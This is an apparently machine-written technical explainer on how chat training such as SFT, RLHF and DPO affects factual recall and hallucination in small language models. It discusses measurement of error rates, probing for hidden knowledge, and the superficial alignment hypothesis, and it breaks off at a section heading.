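# RLHF, factual accuracy and hallucination in small language models

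## How chat models are trained and how factual errors are counted

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) measured the factual recall of downloadable models ranging in size from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

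Small chat models are hard to tell from large ones by tone. When asked the year an obscure university opened, a model with 3 billion parameters may well answer in the same tidy sentence as a model a hundred times larger, but its answer is more likely to be false. Researchers call a fluent but false statement of fact a hallucination. Most chat models are also trained on judgements of which answers are better, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Whether this training removes hallucinations in small models, and why small models produce more of them to begin with, depends on what the model sees during training and what counts as an error.

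### What the model sees at each stage

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all of the data. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more likely. The model learns facts as a by-product. If thousands of documents have "Oslo" after "the capital of Norway is", a model can only predict those documents well by giving Oslo a high probability there. A fact that appears in only two documents affects the parameters far less. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes factual errors partly to the lack of true/false labels on the training text. Pretraining produces a base model, which may answer a question or continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

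Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the base model answer reliably. The model still learns to predict tokens, but the text is now a prompt followed by an example answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 hired contractors wrote example answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and later ranked the model's own answers. Other models now write much of this text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters whose training data anyone can inspect at every stage. For its SFT, the researchers replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1.

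The next step in classic RLHF is to build a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. On these pairs they trained a separate network with 6 billion parameters, which reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$. For each pair, training lowers the loss

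$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gap between two scores therefore translates into a predicted chance of being preferred: a gap of 0 is a coin toss, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. It is a forecast of human liking, and people differ. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Truth was also only one of the things they weighed. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first while collecting training data, and told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

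In the reinforcement learning stage, the chat model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some pretraining text to protect other skills. Apart from that text, the model trains only on its own answers and their scores, so it seems unlikely to learn many new facts at this stage. Even so, the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. Only about 12% of the prompts in the ranking data were open-ended factual questions, so this result mostly concerns other kinds of request, but it gives an idea of how much the manner of a small model's answers can improve people's opinion of them.

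Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result without a reward model. It uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO and RLHF are both forms of preference tuning. The preferences do not always come from people. For many of the Olmo 3 pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. For others, they had a GPT model judge the answers.

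Olmo 3 then also goes through reinforcement learning, but with a different reward for most prompts. A program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the reference, whether code passes its tests, or whether the answer obeys the instructions in the prompt. If the check is for truth, the reward is a correctness reward, as opposed to a reward for being liked. Very little of this training involves facts about the world, though. Of the 171,950 prompts, 64,000 are mathematics, 38,000 test instruction-following and 20,000 are programming. The remaining 50,000 or so are general chat, which another model scores for quality. About 12,000 of those are college-level exam questions with expert-written answers, which come closest to rewarding the model for getting a fact right.

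| Stage | What training uses | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Running text | Starts from the finished GPT-3 | 5.9 trillion tokens, then 150 billion of selected text and long documents |
| SFT | Prompts with example answers | About 13,000 prompts | 2,152,112 prompts |
| Preference data | Better and worse answers to a prompt | 33,000 prompts, for the reward model | 259,922 prompts, for DPO |
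| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, the model's own answers, scores | 31,000 prompts | 171,950 prompts |

The imbalance between the first row and the rest is easier to see in tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives totals for two small models. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens before chat training and 37.5 billion during it, or about 300 to 1. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures are roughly 6.1 trillion and 45 billion, or 135 to 1. These counts suggest that a small chat model learns most of its facts before chat training. They are a poor guide to how much each stage changes behaviour, since a few thousand examples can completely change a model's manner.

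Below, "base model" means the model before chat training, and "instruct model" means the finished chat version. The two stages of training can overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction examples into the later part of base training, and they started the SFT of Olmo 3 Instruct from a sibling model that they had already fine-tuned to reason step by step. Comparing the finished Olmo 3 Instruct with its base therefore measures the combined effect of all these steps, including preference tuning.

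### Which models are small

There is no agreed upper size limit for a "small language model". Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, found papers that put it at 5 billion, 9 billion and about 30 billion parameters. *Less Is More* (2026), on running models inside a phone app, gives "fewer than 3 billion" as typical, but its examples include a model with 3.8 billion.

"Small" here means up to about 14 billion parameters, which is generous by the standards of phone developers. The practical reason for any limit is memory. At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 3 billion parameters needs 6 to 7 gigabytes for its weights alone, and many current phones have 8 gigabytes of memory. Sood and Savelka set their limit for "tiny" models at 3 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a common compression, a model with 14 billion parameters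 fits in the 16 gigabytes of a basic laptop.

Any such definition is hard to apply to closed models. OpenAI sells models called "mini" and "nano", and Anthropic sells one called "Haiku", but neither company discloses how many parameters they have. Outsiders can estimate the number, but according to Li, estimates from price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more. His own method, which infers size from the number of obscure facts a model gets right, has a 90% interval of about a factor of three in either direction, so a model he put at 8 billion parameters could have fewer than 3 billion or as many as 24 billion. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses memorized passages and obtains only lower bounds. A size inferred from a model's factual recall can't be used as evidence that small models recall fewer facts, because the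 reasoning would be circular. Results for "mini" models show how a cheap product performs, but they can't establish the effect of parameter count.

### False from memory, or unfaithful to a document

People use "hallucination" for two failures that need separate tests. In a closed-book test, the model gets a question without a document or search engine, so a correct answer has to come from its weights. Facts the model can supply this way are called its parametric knowledge. In a document-based test, the model gets a text along with the question, and the test checks the answer for claims that the text does not support.

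Answering from memory can be much harder for a model than answering from text it can read. On a sample of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Instruct 7B answered 3.3% correctly from memory and 79.2% with search and web browsing. Training can also affect the two abilities differently. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained small models on anonymized text so that they would learn as few facts as possible. It reports that one such model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 3.9% on a closed-book test called LAMA, compared with 34.7% for a matching model trained on ordinary text. When given a passage to read, however, the models trained on anonymized text were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched more closely how often they were right.

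From here on, "hallucination" refers to false statements from memory, and "unfaithfulness" to claims that a supplied document doesn't support. You can infer little about the rate of one from the rate of the other. Ouyang and colleagues report a "hallucination rate" of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3, but they measured unfaithfulness, using tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the input. The difference is therefore not direct evidence that RLHF makes models more truthful. Their measure counts a true fact added from outside the source as a hallucination, but not an error repeated from the source.

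### Counting errors

Even on closed-book questions, a model can abstain instead of giving a right or wrong answer. Abstaining means declining to give a specific answer, for example by writing "I don't know". There are several reasonable ways to account for abstentions when calculating an error rate, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

Two hypothetical models are given the same 100 questions. Model S, the small one, gets 10 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 70. Model L, the large one, gets 40 right and 45 wrong and abstains on 15.

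| Measure | Calculation | Model S | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 10% | 40% |
| Abstention rate | abstentions ÷ all questions | 70% | 15% |
| Wrong answers over all questions | wrong ÷ all questions | 20% | 45% |
| Wrong answers over attempted questions | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 67% | 53% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions) | 22% | 75% |

Which model hallucinates more depends on the measure. Over the full set of questions, L gives more than twice as many false answers as S. When S does answer, however, it is less reliable than L, because two out of three of its answers are false. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answered falsely instead of abstaining. By this measure L does far worse, although it answers four times as many questions correctly.

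This last definition comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test of 6,000 questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test also has a class for partly correct answers, which are counted in the denominator with wrong answers and abstentions. The measure is useful but easy to misread, because it depends very little on how much a model knows. If S had to answer every question and guessed 5 of its 70 abstentions correctly, it would have 15 right answers and 85 wrong ones, and its hallucination rate would be 100%. A model with 95 right and 5 wrong would also have a rate of 100%, because it never abstained either. *AA-Omniscience* therefore also reports an overall index, the number of right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, on which L scores slightly higher than S (−5 against −10).

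Published hallucination rates do not all use the same denominator. OpenAI gives SimpleQA results for two closed models of unknown size. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly, answered 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, answered 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives hallucination rates of 26% and 75%. The definition used by Jackson and colleagues gives 33% and 99% for the same results. The two models have nearly the same accuracy, so almost all of the difference in their hallucination rates comes from how often they abstain.

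How often a model abstains also depends on its instructions. Jackson and colleagues tell every model before each question that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. The same model may well guess more on a test that leaves out this instruction or gives no credit for abstaining. Below, "hallucination rate" means wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly, unless another denominator is given.

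### The two questions

These measures divide the opening puzzle into two testable questions. The first is whether RLHF and related methods make a small model more accurate. This can be tested by asking the model a fixed set of closed-book questions before and after preference tuning and checking whether the number of right answers goes up. A drop in wrong answers is not enough, because if tuning only turns 20 wrong answers into 20 abstentions, the model is safer to use but no more accurate. The cleanest comparison starts from the SFT model, because a comparison with the base model also credits preference tuning with the effects of SFT.

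The second question is on which measures smaller models state more falsehoods than larger ones with similar training, and why. A small model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but fail to produce it when asked. It may also lack the fact, as a larger model might, and answer anyway. Counting errors can't distinguish these cases because a wrong answer looks the same in each.

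## Storing a fact, reaching it and stating it

Suppose someone asks a model with 7 billion parameters when a small university opened, and it answers 1931 when the truth is 1923. We can't tell from that answer alone whether the model never stored the right year or stored it but would give it in only one attempt out of fifty. Another model might usually write "I don't know", even though it gives 1923 almost every time it tries to answer. "Factual capability" covers storing a fact, reaching it and stating it, and training can change one of these without changing the others.

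| Property | Meaning | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | The weights hold information that picks out the right answer | A classifier that reads the model's internal states, or completion of the source text |
| Reachable | The model produces the answer under some prompt or in some sample | Repeated sampling, pass@k |
| Stated first | The right answer is the model's default answer | Greedy decoding |
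| Answered or abstained | The model gives a specific answer at all | A count of abstentions |
| Style | Wording, length and tone, with the same factual claim | Grading the claim separately from the wording |

### Asking the same question many times

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same question gets the same answer each time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the answers vary. A fact's accessibility is the share of samples that give the correct answer. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) estimated it from 128 samples per question in *Beyond Reasoning*.

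A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If each sample is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice nobody knows $p$. Researchers draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of $k$ samples would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

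The pass@k of a whole test is the average over its questions. Here it is for four invented questions:

| Question | Chance that one sample is right | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 65% | 100% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 18% | 44% | 66% |

The model is the same in every column. Greedy decoding would very likely get A right and C wrong. The result for B depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If they are scattered over thirty different years, the right year may still be the most probable, but if a single wrong year has a probability of 50%, greedy decoding will output that year.

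Real models show a similar spread. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruct models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions covering people's spouses, books' authors, musicians' record labels and products' manufacturers. It took one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers for each question. On average, 21.2% of the greedy answers were right, against 13.3% of answers picked at random from the samples. For 44.3% of the questions, at least one answer was right. Any of these three numbers could fairly be reported as what the models can do, as long as the report identifies which one it is.

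Repeated sampling also separates errors that look identical in a single answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, drew 30 answers per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For some errors on the trivia questions, at least half of the samples gave the same wrong answer. For others, the samples were split almost evenly between a right and a wrong answer, or scattered across more than ten different answers. A model that answers 1931 in all 30 samples is a much harder case than one that alternates between 1931 and the correct year, 1923, because resampling at that scale won't produce the right answer.

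### The same weights with more room to think

A model can recall a fact under one prompt but fail to recall it under another. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested models that can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference must come from how well the model retrieves what it already stores. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, for k up to 100. For Qwen3-32B, pass@k nearly doubled in some cases on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA.

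This is odd, because about 90% of those SimpleQA questions need only a single fact and little reasoning. Two experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash partly explain it. In the first, the researchers replaced the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, and a single "Let me think." helped less, so part of the gain comes from extra computation alone. In the second, they extracted the facts the model recalled while reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest in the prompt with reasoning off. The model had failed to name the tenth king of Nepal, but it named him correctly when the prompt listed the other nine. Filler of the same length did not help.

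Recalled facts can also mislead a model when they are false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the reasoning texts with only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared samples for the same question.

None of the three models is small. Qwen3-32B was the least accurate to begin with and gained the most, which is weak evidence that smaller models might gain too. Reasoning models may also need prompting to recall facts well. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four of them with and without an added instruction to think step by step, and concluded that their default reasoning is not their best for recalling facts.

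### Facts that never come out

For 56% of the questions in *Inside-Out*, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. To test whether the models still stored any of the correct answers, *Inside-Out* used a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer is correct. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer computes for each token as the model processes text.

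The study defines knowledge as a matter of ranking. For a question $q$, take every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and let $\Omega$ be the set of these pairs. With a scoring method $S$, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

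The score can be external, using only the model's output probabilities (such as its probability of writing that answer), or internal, such as the output of a probe. Hidden knowledge exists if an internal score gives a clearly higher $K$ than every external one.

One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. In 1,000 samples it never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The researchers show two correct and four wrong candidates, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model was more likely to write the correct answer in three of the eight pairs, and the probe scored the correct answer higher in all eight.

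The probe had a higher $K$ than the best external score for all three models and all four types of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The probe is unlikely to have learned the facts itself, because the researchers trained it on 2,000 separate questions after removing overlaps with the test. It is also unlikely that it simply favoured answers the model finds probable, since that would have pushed the never-sampled answers down the ranking. It is harder to rule out that the probe responds to plausibility. "Volvo" is in the question, so a preference for answers that resemble the question would get this case right without any knowledge of buses. The probe results are good evidence that the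 weights hold information in favour of the right answer, but that may fall somewhat short of holding the fact.

Orgad and colleagues used probes to choose among their 30 sampled answers per question. For Mistral 7B Instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some of the error types where the model showed no preference for the right answer. However, a probe trained to spot errors on one task rarely beat a simple check of output probabilities on another. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

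### When a right answer is luck

The model that gives the right date once in 100 samples may be guessing. If it has stored only that the university is from the twentieth century and picks a year from that century at random, each sample has a 1% chance of being right, and pass@100 is 63%, the same as for question C in the table. Such a model would average one correct answer in 100 samples without ever having seen the date.

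One way to control for lucky guesses is to choose questions with a vast number of possible answers. *Inside-Out* left out questions about capitals, because there are only about 200 of them, and kept questions about spouses. Another way is to require the model to answer correctly more than once. Yang and colleagues set aside training questions with one or two correct answers in 128 samples because they could not distinguish those results from noise. A model guessing at random among 100 years would average 1.3 correct answers in 128 samples, but would get nine or more on fewer than one question in 100,000. Requiring several correct answers also guards against grading mistakes. In *Inside-Out*, another language model graded the answers, and about 9% of the answers about manufacturers that it marked correct were wrong.

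A third control is to check whether anything in the model favours the lucky answer. The three small models produced at least one right answer for 44.3% of the questions, but using the probe to choose among the answers gave a right one for only 23.7%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that guessing may account for some of the gap. The probe will have missed some facts, but a high pass@1000 probably still overstates what a small model has stored.

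Repeated sampling can't distinguish a stored fact from an educated guess, because a model that infers a nationality from a name will give the same answer in all 100 samples. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) had BERT, an early language model, complete sentences such as "The native language of Mammootty is". Its first choice for this Indian actor was Malayalam, the correct answer, and its second was Tamil. This ranking is consistent with either a stored fact or a guess from the sound of the name. *E-BERT* (2019) tested for such guesses by asking BERT in which language "Jean" or "Marais" is a common name. If BERT answers French, its correct answer about the native language of Jean Marais is weak evidence that it stored the fact. This filter flagged 58% of the native-language questions. Another check is to search the training text. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language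 Models* (2024) lists facts that a model can predict even though they are absent from that text, such as that Pierre Blanchar's native language is French.

A model that guesses this way has stored something true about French names but perhaps nothing about the man. Its answer counts towards accuracy but is poor evidence that it has stored the fact. People whose names suggest the wrong country make a better test.

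### Completing the sentence but missing the question

A model may complete a passage about Oasis with the name of the Boardwalk, the club where the band played its first gig, yet fail to answer which famous band played its first gig there. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models for such gaps, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as stored if the model is usually right when it completes the source passage, or when it answers a question placed after that passage. It counts a fact as known only if the model is usually right on four questions asked without the passage. Two of these reverse the fact, which in the Oasis example means giving the club and asking for the band.

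By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall between a quarter and a third of them. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, which require one success out of two for storage but four out of four for recall. But the direction of the question also seems to matter. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. With multiple-choice options, reversed questions were no harder for any model, and rewording a question made no significant difference. Small models have a more basic problem with storage. Gemma 3 1B failed to store 85% of the facts.

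The study also found that, in models built for reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, but only 5–20% of those that were not stored. This is some evidence that the models weren't just guessing correctly by luck, which should have made the two rates closer, although stored facts may also be easier to guess.

### Declining to answer, and style

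A model may decline a question that it could have answered correctly. *NameBERT* (2026) tested models on the 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answer is a person's name. GPT-4o got 33.6% of them right, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined about 60%. The refusals don't show how many of those names Claude could have produced. Measuring that would require sampling answers to the same questions under a prompt that discourages abstaining. *Inside-Out* used such a prompt with two of its models, telling them to try their best. Declining usually loses a correct answer if the model would be right 80 times out of 100, but almost always prevents an error if it would be right only once.

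Small models have some internal information that could guide this choice. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe applied at the end of a trivia question, before the model began its answer, could partly predict whether the answer would be right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.76 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.77 for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Style is anything that can change without changing the claim. "1923" and "Great question! The university welcomed its first students in 1923" should get the same mark for accuracy. Hedging is a borderline case. "Probably 1923" is a specific answer, but "some time in the 1920s" is less specific, and a grader needs a rule for it. Calderon and colleagues separately labelled answers that were correct at a different level of detail and left them out of the score.

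### Two versions of "only style"

The claim that chat training changes only style can be strong or weak. The strong version is that the tuned model stores the same facts as its base, recalls them as easily, gives the same first answers and abstains on the same questions, with only the wording different. The weak version is that tuning adds no new facts to the weights, though it may change recall and abstention.

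A rise or fall in first-answer accuracy beyond noise counts against the strong claim, as does a change in how often the model abstains. Neither counts against the weak claim if the base model could already produce the same answers in some of its samples. For example, Yang and colleagues raised the accuracy of small instruct models with a correctness reward, and attribute the gain mainly to answers that the models already gave occasionally.

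The weak claim is much harder to refute. You would need a fact that the tuned model reliably produces, that nobody could guess, and that the base model did not store. The last condition is hard to show, because even 1,000 wrong samples from the base model do not prove that the fact is missing.

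## The argument that alignment training teaches only style

The claim that chat training changes only style is usually called the superficial alignment hypothesis. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name, using "alignment" to mean SFT and preference tuning together. According to the hypothesis, a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. The pretraining text contains many formats, such as exam papers, forum threads and encyclopedia articles, and chat training teaches the model which of them to use when it talks to a person. A format is much easier to learn than a body of knowledge, so a small set of examples should be enough to teach one.

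Zhou and colleagues expect the right format to expose knowledge that the base model already had, which is closer to the weak version of "only style" than to the strong one.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested the last step of the argument. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens, without any preference tuning. They picked 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the rest themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the answers of the resulting model, LIMA, with those of five other models on 300 prompts. For each pair, they chose the better answer or said that neither was significantly better.

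The headline figures are that LIMA's answer was as good or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, a model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. A critical forum post, *MetaAI*, objects that these figures count every tie as a success. It gives the wins and losses separately:

| Opponent | LIMA better | Neither clearly better | Opponent better |
|---|---|---|---|
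| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

LIMA lost to GPT-4 about three times as often as it won. But most of these comparisons are weak evidence for or against the hypothesis, because the opponents started from different base models. GPT-4 may have won because of better pretraining, as the hypothesis would predict. Only Alpaca 65B started from the same base model as LIMA. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on 52,000 examples, and people still preferred LIMA twice as often, which is decent evidence that a thousand well-chosen examples can teach a format people like.

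Another complaint in the post is that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks, not even one for general knowledge. Some commenters defended them, pointing out that benchmark questions can leak into training data and that GPT-4 was the hardest opponent available. This seems a fair defence of human judgement in general, but it doesn't address factual accuracy, because the crowd workers only said which answer they preferred.

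In one conversation printed in *LIMA*, the model plays a scientist with a time machine who visits the first Moon landing, and it correctly mentions Neil Armstrong's first step. Three requests later, it writes an equally fluent essay in which Buzz Aldrin steps onto the Moon before Armstrong. Someone judging the essay on tone and structure could easily miss the error.

Zhou and colleagues did run experiments on a small model, LLaMA 7B. They increased its fine-tuning data up to 16-fold, using filtered answers from Stack Exchange, but ChatGPT did not rate the model's answers as more helpful. Filtering the training answers for quality raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Since the ratings measured helpfulness, the lack of improvement from more data may or may not apply to the number of true statements.

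### Which tokens change

If chat training only selects a format, a base model and its chat version should differ mostly on words that belong to the format. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They generated an answer to a question from the chat model with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

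Across 1,000 prompts, Llama 2 7B and its chat version had the same first-choice token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Lin and colleagues also compared two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, and only 5–7% of positions were shifted in any of the three pairs. The tokens that often shifted were words like "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To", along with greetings, apologies and safety warnings. In an answer about the Chihuahua, by contrast, the breed's name and most of the details about its weight and length were also the base model's first choice.

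The disagreement was largest at the start of an answer and faded after that. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), likewise describes chat training as concentrating probability on fewer tokens early in the answer. This makes sense if the opening words settle the format. Lin and colleagues found that the base model could continue with a good answer by itself after the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

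The method makes agreement somewhat easier, though, because at every position the base model continues the chat model's text instead of its own. If the chat model has already written that a university opened "shortly after the First World War", the base model is more likely to rank 1923 first than if it had been given only the question. High agreement late in an answer is therefore weak evidence that the base model would have made the same claims on its own.

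Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the effect of chat training is superficial. Their definition relies on the last step of a language model's computation, where an output layer multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible next token. They froze the rest of the base model and trained only a correction to this matrix, $\Delta W$, to minimize

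$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{chat}}\,\|\,P_{\text{base}+\Delta W}\big)$$

which is the gap between the next-token probabilities of the chat model and those of the altered base model. Whatever the altered model can copy this way counts as superficial, since the layers that combine information from different words haven't changed.

Chen and colleagues applied this to Llama 2. The maths test in the table consists of grade-school word problems. The other test, TruthfulQA, uses questions that invite common misconceptions, and its score is the share of answers that are both true and informative.

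| Test and model size | Base model | Base with new output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Maths, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

Across the two sizes, the new output layer recovered 58% of the gain in maths, 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, and all of the gain on tests of toxic and harmful answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the unrecovered gains to reasoning and the use of context. In one of their examples, a question about the cost of some pastries, the altered base model laid out the steps as neatly as the chat model but added \$204, \$160 and \$330 to get \$894. The chat model got the correct total, \$694. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the difference lies in stylistic tokens but that reasoning may not be so superficial.

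Another experiment somewhat supports the idea that the recovered part contains few facts. Chen and colleagues learned a correction from the 7B chat model, this time using only the base model's highest token scores as input, and applied it to the 13B base model. TruthfulQA rose from 23% to 55%, exactly as much as with a correction made for the 13B model itself. It seems unlikely that such a simple adjustment could carry many new facts from a smaller model to a larger one.

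But a change that is "superficial" in this sense can still affect facts, because the output layer makes the final choice between "1923" and "1931" just as it does between "Hello" and "However". The probes in *Inside-Out* suggest that hidden states often favour a right answer the model doesn't write, and a new output layer could in principle lead the model to write some of those answers. That would change factual accuracy and still count as superficial. The TruthfulQA results may already include some of this effect, although a base model also scores lower on that test for being uninformative. Chen and colleagues also trained the correction on questions from the same benchmarks, including 717 from TruthfulQA, so it may work less well on other questions.

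### Getting the same answers from the base model

The claim that knowledge comes from pretraining can be tested fairly directly. If the base model already has the knowledge it needs, a good prompt should get it to give the chat model's answers without further training.

Lin and colleagues built such a prompt and called it URIAL. It contains general instructions for an assistant and three example questions with carefully styled answers. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every question. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 instructions on several scales from 1 to 5. On the factuality scale, the base Llama 2 7B scored 3.14 with a plain prompt and 4.16 with URIAL, while the chat version scored 4.26. The base Mistral 7B scored 4.50 with URIAL, higher than the official instruct version's 4.29.

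Three examples can't contain the facts needed for 800 instructions, so the improvement must come from the model's weights. But part of it probably doesn't reflect better recall, because a base model that continues with more questions instead of answering makes few factual claims to rate. It is also unclear how many errors on obscure points GPT-4 would have noticed.

Lin and colleagues also found a case where the chat model did worse. Asked whether Facebook had changed its company name, Mistral 7B with URIAL gave the new name, Meta, but Mistral 7B Instruct said the name had not changed. Lin and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the model forget. The two models saw different prompts, so the prompt could also be the cause, but the strong version of "only style" rules out this kind of difference.

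Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared whole answers to 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended requests for things like advice. On the disputed questions, the base Llama 2 7B model averaged 37 words and usually took one side, while its chat version averaged 412 words and much more often presented both sides. The chat model's answers also resembled each other more than the base model's did, which could mean that chat training suppresses information. To check, Lake and colleagues searched five base answers per question for content that the chat answer lacked, and found that most of it was unhelpful. They argue that the chat model gathers into one answer what the base model spreads over several.

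They then tried to make base models reproduce the chat answers. For each question they took five answers from the prompted base model and kept the one closest to a chat answer. They measured closeness by reducing each answer to its set of distinct word stems and dividing the number of shared stems by the number in either set:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

On the open-ended requests, the best prompt reached a similarity of 0.33, compared with an average of 0.34 between two answers from the chat model itself. On the disputed questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. Lake and colleagues report finding no content in the chat answers that the base model could not supply.

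I would put less weight on this than the numbers suggest, for two reasons.

The most successful prompt for the open-ended requests included GPT-4's summary of the answer that the base model was supposed to match, so some of the content may have come from the prompt. Word overlap also changes little when a fact changes. If two answers have 20 distinct stems each and differ only in the year, they share 19 of their 21 combined stems, a similarity of 0.90, even if one is true and the other false.

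### One token can decide the truth

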